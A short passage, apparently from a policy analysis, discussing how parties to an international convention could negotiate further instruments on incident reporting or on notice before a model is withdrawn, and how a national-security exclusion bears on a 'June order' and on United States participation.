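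Governments that still want binding rules could build on the convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Its parties could negotiate one on incident reports or on notice before a model is withdrawn. They would have to decide whether the convention's exclusion for national security should also apply to the new instrument. The June order would probably have been lawful under an instrument with that exclusion, but the United States would be unlikely to join one without it.
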